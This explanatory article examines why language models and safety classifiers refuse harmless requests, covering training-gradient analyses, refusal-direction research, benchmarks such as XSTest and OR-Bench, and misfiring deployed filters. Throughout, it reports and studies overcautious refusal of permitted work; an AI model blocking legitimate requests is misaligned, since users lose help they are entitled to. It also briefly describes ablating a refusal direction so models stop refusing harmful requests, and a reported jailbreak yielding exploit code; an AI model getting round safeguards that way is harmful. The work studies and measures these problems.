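$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. (This compares two replies and isn't a distance to the learned line.) If the refusal is twice as probable as the answer, $m$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

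Now take one training step on harmful examples only. Let $\bar g$ be their average gradient, $g'$ the gradient for the lookalike paired with the refusal, and $g$ its gradient with the helpful answer. For a small step size $\eta$, the margin changes by approximately

$$m(\theta - \eta \bar g) - m(\theta) \approx \eta \, \langle g' - g,\ \bar g \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. The margin grows if $\bar g$ is more closely aligned with $g'$ than with $g$, meaning that learning to refuse harmful requests raises the probability of refusing the lookalike more than it raises the probability of answering it.

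To find out how much of this comes from the ten shared directions, Chen and colleagues split the inner product in two. If $P$ keeps only the part of a gradient that lies in those directions and $I - P$ keeps the rest, then

$$A = \langle P(g'-g),\, P\bar g\rangle, \qquad R = \langle (I-P)(g'-g),\, (I-P)\bar g\rangle.$$

A small enough step is certain to increase the margin when $A > |R|$, meaning that the shared directions favour refusal by more than anything outside them could offset. This condition does not include the lookalike's own label. A correct label adds a separate step towards the helpful answer, and whether the margin grows overall depends on which step changes it more.

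Across three models and five stages of training, the condition held for 70–84% of lookalikes that the models hadn't trained on. The formula was less good at predicting how far each request would move. After a training step on harmful examples, the rank correlation between predicted and observed changes was only 0.24 to 0.37.

When the training data include lookalikes, the push towards refusal also doesn't usually outweigh their effect. After ordinary training on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were lookalikes with helpful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average margin on new lookalikes fell from 0.215 to −0.093. The harmful examples seem to slow the correction without cancelling it. Chen and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish that this push is the only cause of false refusals.

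### Changing the training step

Their remedy, GOAL, makes two changes to training. One is gradient projection. When the model trains on a lookalike, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies in the ten refusal directions:

$$\tilde g = g - Pg.$$

Harmful and ordinary examples keep their full gradients. For most of the lookalikes tested, the discarded part of the step made the helpful answer more likely but raised the log-probability of refusal more. A step along $-Pg$ raises the log-probability of the answer by about $\eta\|Pg\|^2$ and that of the refusal by about $\eta\langle Pg', Pg\rangle$, and the second quantity was larger for 70–76% of these lookalikes.

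The other change is a contrastive loss, an extra penalty that is high when the model's last layer represents a harmful request and a lookalike similarly, or represents two requests of the same kind differently.

Chen and colleagues trained each model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes. They compared GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model answered in two tests, as judged by GPT-5.1.

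| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | OR-Bench-Hard | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |
| | OKTest | 64.0 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OR-Bench-Hard | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| | OKTest | 76.0 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | OR-Bench-Hard | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| | OKTest | 72.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | OR-Bench-Hard | 84.4 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| | OKTest | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.0 |

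For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that a hundred correctly labelled lookalikes can greatly reduce false refusals by themselves. GOAL improved results further in nearly every case. Its training lookalikes came from OR-Bench-Hard, XSTest and PHTest, so results on two other tests, OKTest and CoCoNot, are better evidence of how it handles new requests. On CoCoNot, models trained with GOAL answered between 1 and 7 percentage points more requests than those given ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were smallest for Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four models, which already answered most harmless requests.

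With GOAL, the models responded safely to 96–98% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, at least as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. Human raters found false refusals in 10% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 200 lookalikes with GOAL, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions are removed. With projection but no contrastive loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 72% of OR-Bench-Hard, up from 66% with ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 60% when they removed ten random directions instead, and 51% when they removed the main directions of ordinary requests. This is causal evidence that the benefit depends on removing directions taken from harmful examples, although it doesn't confirm every step of the explanation.

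Another intervention halved the weight of the harmful examples in training. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 96.7% of OKTest prompts, up from 92.3%, which supports the idea that harmful examples push harmless lookalikes towards refusal. But its XSTest score didn't improve, and its share of safe responses on JailbreakBench dropped from 96% to 86%.

### Is there a single refusal direction?

The directions in GOAL are directions of change in a model's weights. An older line of research looked for refusal in activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the averages gave them a direction $r$. They then removed it from each activation $x$:

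$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. They did this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect. One Gemma model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions provide causal evidence about what controls refusals in a trained model, but they don't explain why training produces false refusals. The direction also comes from examples far from the safety boundary, since the harmless requests were everyday instructions. It may therefore combine harmful intent with alarming wording and any other difference between the harmful and harmless requests.

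According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues showed that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions that work independently. A false refusal could therefore start with a wrong judgement of harm or with a refusal mechanism that responds to something other than harm.

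Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unclear questions and of harmless requests. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Yet adding any of them to a model's activations had almost the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate rose from 50% to at least 92% for harmful requests and from 50% to at least 93% for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

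Removing directions was more selective. On a mixed set of requests, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a single direction built from all eleven kinds eliminated 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core but also have specialised features.

Adding a refusal direction works much like lowering a filter's threshold. The model refuses more requests of every kind but gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless lookalikes.

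### Imbalance, lost context and broad policies

A simpler explanation for false refusals is that the training data contain too many refusals and too few answers. The overall numbers don't support it. Lu and colleagues used twenty ordinary instructions for every refusal, and their models still refused more than 20% of lookalikes. Xue and colleagues tested the idea directly by training the modified Llama 3 with either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training examples. With the large set, it refused 57% of the everyday requests in a test called Koala and 96% of a set of school maths problems. With the small set, it refused 21% and 1%. (The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", a rough method.)

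Replacing the 248 requests with loose paraphrases raised refusals on Koala back to 60%. Similarity to the harmful examples therefore mattered far more than quantity. However, the share of harmful requests in another test that got past the model rose from 1.4% with the ordinary instructions to 8% with the 248 requests. Balance still matters, as the experiment with halved weights shows, but mainly among examples that resemble each other. OpenAI's filter, for example, probably had plenty of safe text, but it had only four safe examples containing "all immigrants".

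A model may also respond to alarming words such as "blow up" and miss the context that makes them harmless, such as "balloon". Kim and Kim removed words from XSTest questions and measured how much each removal changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. They then sorted the most influential words by hand. In the model trained with stock apologies, the most influential words were alarming in 48 of 79 questions and irrelevant in another 24. In the model trained without apologies, they were relevant to the question's meaning in 78 of the 79. The change in training data caused this difference, though sorting the words involved judgement.

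The fading separation in deeper layers could be another sign of lost context, and the contrastive loss is one way to test that. Used without gradient projection, it raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 66% to 69%, but lowered the share on PHTest from 91% to 90%. Gemma improved more on OR-Bench-Hard, from 58% to 64%. Keeping the two groups apart seems to help somewhat, so lost context is probably only part of the problem.

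Finally, some apparent false refusals may correctly follow a broad policy. This can't explain Kim and Kim's results, because the requests and verdicts were identical in every version of their training data. It can't explain the "all immigrants" error either, given what OpenAI's policy allowed. It is harder to rule out for released models, because the people who write a test decide which of its requests count as harmless, and a developer may have deliberately drawn the line elsewhere. Llama-2-7B-Chat, asked whether "they" had really decided to "shitcan" a project, declined to confirm anything and objected to the language. A rule about politeness might explain the objection but is unlikely to explain the refusal. When a model refuses a question about weapons or drugs, an outsider often can't tell whether the developer intended the refusal. Training a model on the test writers' verdicts may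 then raise its score by making its policy more permissive, even if the boundary it had learned already matched the developer's.

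## How can a test show where a model has drawn the line?

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they set aside before training. These come from the same source as the training examples, so they have the same gap around the policy's line. On the earlier danger scale, the model with its line at 0.575 would get a perfect score on such a test, even though the policy's line is at 0.70.

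Real datasets have gaps like this in their wording. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows, in either the training set or the test set. A model can therefore do well on both sets without understanding the sentences, by treating those words as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow.

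### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use that example to argue for a different kind of test. They take an ordinary test example $x$ and alter it slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. If $d$ measures how much two inputs differ, the correct boundary around $x$ consists of nearby inputs with their correct labels:

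$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from $B_\epsilon(x)$. The smallest useful one is a contrast pair, with one case on each side of the line. A model $f$ is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right:

$$\text{consistency}_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

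A model's contrast consistency on a dataset is the percentage of contrast sets in which it classifies every example correctly, including the original. Nobody has a good formula for the distance $d$ between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues let experts decide what counted as a small change. In one film review, the experts turned a premise that was "promising" but "fails miserably" into one that was "perfect", and left most of the other words alone.

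The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. The models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the altered examples than on the original tests, and their consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the altered examples weren't simply harder.

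One of the ten tasks was to work out sentence structure. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", but in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with "spaghetti". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test reached a consistency of only 17.3% on sentences like these. It nearly always gave the same answer whatever followed "with".

For most of the datasets, each altered example took one to three minutes to write. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing examples because a particular model gets them wrong, since the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also warn that although a contrast set can show that a model has misplaced the line, a model that passes may still have misplaced it, because no set includes every case near the line.

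### How 90% accuracy can hide a bad line

Suppose a test has 100 contrast sets of five cases each, and a model gets 450 of the 500 cases right, for an accuracy of 90%. If the 50 mistakes fall in 50 different sets, its consistency (the share of sets it gets entirely right) is 50%. If the mistakes fall independently at random, consistency is about $0.9^5$, or 59%. Consistency reaches 90% only if the mistakes fill ten sets completely.

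Accuracy and consistency can differ even more when a test mixes clear cases with close ones. Suppose a test has 800 clear cases and 100 contrast pairs, and a filter that blocks every request containing an alarming word gets all the clear cases right. Both requests in each pair contain the same alarming word, so the filter blocks both and is right about one. Its accuracy is $(800 + 100)/1000$, again 90%, but its consistency is zero.

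### HateCheck and XSTest

In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues brought this kind of testing to content filters. They used earlier research and interviews with civil-society groups to list 29 things that a hate-speech detector should handle, and wrote test cases for each. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. Both include harmless cases that share wording with hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The original suite exposed serious weaknesses in academic models and two commercial ones.

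Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest*, the best-known test of this kind for chatbot refusals. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word in a harmless sense ("kill a Python process"), some are set in a video game, and others ask for a definition or about a historical event. They then changed as little as possible to write 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person. Most safe questions have their own counterpart, but for discrimination and privacy, two safe questions share each unsafe one.

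With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully or partly refused every unsafe question. It also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. Since it got every unsafe counterpart right, its consistency equals the share of safe questions it fully answered, about 40%. Its accuracy over all 450 questions was 67%.

Röttger and colleagues read every reply themselves, because models refuse in many ways. They compared their labels with a quicker method that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" at the start of a reply. Phrase matching ranked the five model set-ups in the same order on safe questions, but its refusal rates were wrong. It counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster. For one Mistral model, it found refusals in 7.5% of replies to unsafe questions, whereas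 the human readers found full or partial refusals in 36%.

### Why one refusal rate isn't enough

A low refusal rate on harmless prompts can mean that the line is in the right place or that it is too permissive. To tell these apart, a test also needs the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two:

$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}},$$

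where each $r$ is the share of that kind of prompt that the model refuses. J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. It is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, and negative for one that refuses harmless prompts more.

The policy's line is at 0.70 on the danger scale. Suppose a test has harmless prompts spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.70 and harmful ones spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.90.

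| Learned line | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (too strict) | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.80 (too permissive) | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| No sharp line | 25% | 75% | 0.5 |

The harmless refusal rate alone can't separate the model with the correct line from the permissive one. J can, but it can't distinguish between the strict model, the permissive model and a model that confuses the two kinds of prompt. A reader needs both rates to tell those three apart. J also weights the two errors equally, which a developer worried about dangerous requests may not accept.

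In XSTest, if partial refusals count as refusals, Llama 2 had a J (the refusal rate on unsafe questions minus the rate on safe ones) of 0.40 and the Mistral model 0.34. Llama 2 refused too many safe questions, while Mistral refused only 1.6% of them but answered most of the unsafe ones. Adding safety instructions to Mistral raised its refusal rate to 18.8% on safe questions and 96.5% on unsafe ones, which raised its J to 0.78.

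### OR-Bench and the trade-off between errors

Writing contrast pairs by hand limits the size of a test. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five requests meant to look harmful but be harmless. For example, a question about breaking into a house became a question from somebody who had lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they flagged a request, another model answered it, and the request stayed in the test if the three judged the answer harmless.

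OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 harmless prompts and about 600 harmful ones. It also includes a harder set of 1,000 harmless prompts, each refused by at least three large models. The rewritten prompts often differ from the originals in several ways, so OR-Bench measures refusal rates on harmless and harmful prompts rather than consistency on close pairs.

Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.89. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how strict they were. If they had differed mainly in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones, the better models would have refused more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones, making the correlation negative.

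But the correlation describes a group of models and doesn't mean that a developer must accept one error to reduce the other. These are the rates for six of the 32, all now old:

| Model | Hard harmless refused | Harmful refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.0% | 99.7% | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 97.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% | 62.1% | 0.49 |
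| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | 12.7% | 96.5% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.0% | 70.0% | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo refused the same share of harmless prompts, but GPT-4-turbo refused far more of the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less than half as many harmless prompts as Claude 3 Opus, but almost as many harmful ones.

The selection of the hard prompts distorts some of these figures. A prompt counted as hard only if three of about six models refused it, so the strictest of the six supplied most of the refusals and were bound to score badly. Claude 3 Opus was one of them. It refused only 9.0% of the full set of 80,000 prompts, which would give it a J of about 0.89 instead of 0.07. GPT-4-turbo had an advantage because it was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were safe.

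Later studies found no such correlation, partly because they measured something else. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and compared how often each one refused OR-Bench's harmless prompts with how often it gave unsafe replies to the harmful ones. A model can answer a harmful prompt safely, for instance by correcting its premise, so the rate of unsafe replies isn't simply the opposite of the refusal rate. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, whereas a trade-off would make it clearly negative. But the result depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of the harmful ones. Without it, the correlation in their figures is about −0.38.

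The measure of harm was also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges grade every reply. The refusal rates that the two judges recorded for the models were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but the rates of unsafe replies correlated at only 0.36. Noise like this can hide a real relationship. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a correlation of −0.10 between violations and refusals of harmless instructions among 72 models that directed a healthcare robot. The trade-off in OR-Bench therefore seems to depend on the models and on the measure of safety.

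### Can models label the test?

When models write a test and also label it, some prompts marked harmless will be harmful, and refusing those is correct. Cui and colleagues estimated that their three voting models let through 16% of harmful prompts. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, the share left after filtering would be

$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.16} \approx 1.8\%.$$

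The 16% comes from a check of 100 prompts, and the published percentages are consistent with four mistakes among 25 harmful prompts. Five votes set the correct label for each prompt, and one of them was the voting models' own verdict.

Even if 1.8% of the full set is mislabelled, the share in the hard set could be much higher, because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Suppose that half of the mislabelled prompts drew enough refusals to enter the hard set, but only 2% of the harmless ones did. Nearly a third of the hard set would then be mislabelled. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set may contain harmful or debatable prompts. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking prompts by hand. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used a manually filtered set of 962 prompts from OR-Bench.

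In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for medical questions. They took 2,306 harmful health requests from existing datasets and had the model Kimi-K2 rewrite them into 39,886 apparently harmless ones. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven guard models classified as harmless. The human check they describe covered the topic labels of 196 harmful requests, so the "harmless" labels depend on the guard models, whose boundaries may be wrong.

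One of the supposedly harmless prompts is a request for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues" to support "an illusory melanocytic story". This seems to mean presenting the colours in skin images so that they support a false account of a mole or melanoma. Fifteen of the 30 models refused the request. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an ambiguous request that several specialised medical models understood. But the guard models may have passed it because they missed the meaning behind the jargon, in which case the refusals were correct.

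The hardest 1,000 prompts were ones that at least ten of the 30 tested models refused. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of these, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1% and Qwen-Max 0.1%. Qwen-Max also refused fewer harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models, so its low figure may partly reflect a more permissive line.

Phrase matching also affects these rates. Zhang and colleagues used it to count refusals, then had another model, Grok-4, judge whether each reply gave at least a partial answer. Qwen-Max gave one for only about 70% of the prompts, although almost none of its replies counted as refusals. GPT-5 had high rates of both refusals and useful answers, so phrase matching probably counted some replies as refusals when they declined one part of a request and helped with the rest.

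Detecting refusals by their phrasing remains common because it takes few resources. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the start of a reply with standard refusal phrases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a collection of replies from 26 models to a small part of the test, also classifies replies by their phrases, but it includes the full replies so other researchers can regrade them.

### Image generators

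*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests false refusals in text-to-image models. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn harmless but alarming-sounding questions into image requests in seven categories, and to write new requests for two more. The same model removed requests it classified as harmful. People then checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category at least 92% of the prompts the model had labelled harmless were harmless. To drop prompts that were too bland, the researchers gave each one to another model eight times and kept those it refused often enough, which left 4,600 harmless prompts. They then rewrote a sample of these to make 1,785 harmful prompts, so the two sets are closely related.

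They evaluated five image generators, counting DALL-E 3 twice because it behaved differently through its API and on the ChatGPT website. As in OR-Bench, models that responded safely to more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. On average, the website version of DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of harmless prompts and 76.3% of harmful ones, for a J of 0.25. The API version refused fewer of both, 18.5% and 57.2%, but had a higher J of 0.39.

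For illegal activities, two systems had a clearly negative J. The website version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of harmless prompts and 67% of harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair, a request for a video-game scene about planning heroin-smuggling routes was refused, but a request for a picture of people charting such routes in a warehouse was accepted. Moving a threshold wouldn't correct this kind of error, because the harmful request seems to be ranked as safer than the harmless one.

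Cheng and colleagues had to assume a policy to decide which refusals were false. They treated educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, though a provider might forbid it. A developer with a different policy can change the instructions and generate a new test. For a provider that allows only works by dead authors, they produced prompts about *Hamlet*, Mozart and Van Gogh.

### Do good scores carry over to real use?

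Newer models do very well on XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas found several, including Qwen-2.5-72B, that refused none of its safe questions. These models may have learned to read context better, or their developers may have trained them on the test, which has been public since 2023. Chen and colleagues openly took some of GOAL's training examples from XSTest and OR-Bench. Such examples can be useful for training, but they can't then be used to test the same model. When a model's training data are secret, newly written questions of the same types could help show which explanation is right. Cui and colleagues plan to keep generating new prompts for the same reason.

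A test also needs prompts that people might send. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that XSTest's questions about James Bond's social security number or discrimination against white grapes are contrived, though refusing them is still evidence that a model reacts to single words. Cheng and colleagues note that their machine-written prompts may follow fixed patterns and lack the variety of human requests.

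A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 refused half of the hardest prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench, which many models had already refused, yet Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a refusal rate of 0.08% on the company's own set of harmless requests. Neither rate can predict how often an ordinary user will meet a false refusal. Records from deployed systems are better evidence of that.

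At rates this low, small differences between models mean little. The margin of error on the 0.08% was 0.09 percentage points. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% of harmless requests, Sonnet 4.5 0.05% and Opus 4.5 0.23%. Opus 4.5 also responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests, so the harmful requests in the test leave almost no room to measure improvement.

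More recent models still make both kinds of error on specialised tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions in the healthcare-robot test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model on the company's general test. But on programming tasks related to cybersecurity, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 may have a stricter line without being any better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. Outsiders can't calculate whether J rose or fell without both rates for each model.

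A test of the model alone can also miss refusals that come from a separate filter. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin that blocks some harmless requests. A user blocked this way has reached the classifier's line, which may differ from the model's own.

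## Where do deployed filters misfire?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Separate classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for dangerous biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually hands it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

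### Nearly all of biology

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology, as Anthropic intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could beat experts at some complex biological tasks and might give real help to someone developing a weapon. Useful and harmful biology work are also hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months, so it started with a very broad one.

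*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, shows how broadly the classifier misfires. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
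| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model without Fable 5's filter, answered all 120 questions. The questions the filter blocked included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise. The test ran in Claude Code, where a block produced an error message instead of a fallback. Such an error can halt a larger job that depends on the answer.

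The overall rate of 36% depends on how many of the eight subjects are close to biology, so it doesn't show how often the filter would trigger in anyone's ordinary use. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right. If biology came up in 2% of sessions and the filter blocked every one, that would add only two percentage points to the average, but a biology student couldn't use the model for coursework.

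The classifier blocked more school questions than virology questions, and the test's write-up infers that it can't distinguish a mention of biology from biological research. But a filter built to block nearly all biology would give the same result even if it could distinguish them. The gap was also four questions, which would turn up about one time in ten if the true rates for the two subjects were equal.

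Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, and no policy against weapons would forbid a question about giraffes. But they are weak evidence that the classifier learned the boundary badly, because it was blocking roughly what Anthropic wanted it to block. The chemistry results are harder to explain this way. Anthropic's account of the launch mentions only biology, yet the classifier blocked a question about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components. Unless Anthropic also had a very broad rule about chemical weapons, the classifier's blocking had probably spread from biology to chemistry.

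### What an 85% reduction means

Over the summer Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to allow and block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data prepared from the revised rules. On 7 August it reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

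The 85% is a reduction, so calculating the new filter's blocking rate requires the old filter's rate at launch. The new filter blocks about 15% of biology questions if the old one blocked all of them, and 7.5% if it blocked half.

A count of fallbacks also mixes correct blocks with false refusals. Suppose users send 1,000 biology requests, of which the policy forbids 100, and the launch filter blocks all 1,000. After an 85% reduction, the new filter blocks 150. Those could be all 100 forbidden requests and 50 harmless ones, or 60 forbidden requests and 90 harmless ones, in which case the filter would miss 40 forbidden requests.

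Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a miss rate for either version or the share of harmless questions that the filter still blocks. It says only that the company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). A diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful side, and the announcement also says the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Both changes are plausible, since the rewrite narrowed the safety margin and gave the classifier more detailed examples. The published figures can't show how much each contributed.

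Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same 85% figure in its coverage of Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's, so the figure most likely refers to the August improvement, not a further one.

### A cybersecurity policy that moved

For cybersecurity, the rules themselves are public. In July Anthropic sorted requests into four tiers and described how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each.

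| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, evading antivirus software | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many, block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | secure coding, log analysis, incident response | allow |

Much of the low-risk tier falls in the safety margin. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests, but it blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk ones slip through. (Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of each error.)

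In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it places the behaviour inside the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The maximum-margin rule would predict this side effect, because new unsafe examples that resemble ordinary debugging move the learned boundary closer to ordinary debugging.

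Security researchers had complained about the filter before this change. According to SC Media, one at IBM wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but secure coding is in the tier that Anthropic never meant to block. The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions in the exam test, so it may react more to tasks than to questions of fact.

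Anthropic changed its policy with Fable 5.1 and now allows the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. This is mainly a defender's task because attackers often have only the compiled program. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Under the July rules, Anthropic had aimed to block searches for any vulnerability that other widely available models couldn't find. A request that Fable 5 blocked and Fable 5.1 answers may therefore have been blocked correctly under the old rules, and the classifier needn't have become better at telling cases apart. The new rule is also easier to learn, since a classifier can detect whether a file contains source code but not what its owner intends.

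Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives, and the drop reflects both the new policy and any improvement in the learned boundary. A fairer comparison uses requests that both policies allow. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations with two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than the filters of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's filter also got full marks on Anthropic's test of harmful requests.

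Together, these results suggest that the filter's boundary is better placed, but that conclusion depends on how close the harmful test cases were to it. If all of them were clear attacks, Anthropic could have moved the boundary across the gap between defensive coding and those attacks, and neither test would have revealed harmful requests that the filter had started to miss.

The training data may help explain why the filter still blocks harmless work. Anthropic started from forbidden exchanges, added variants that imitate jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), and then added attacks from automated testers. If these additions bring the unsafe examples closer to the policy's line than the safe ones are, the learned line will tend to be too strict.

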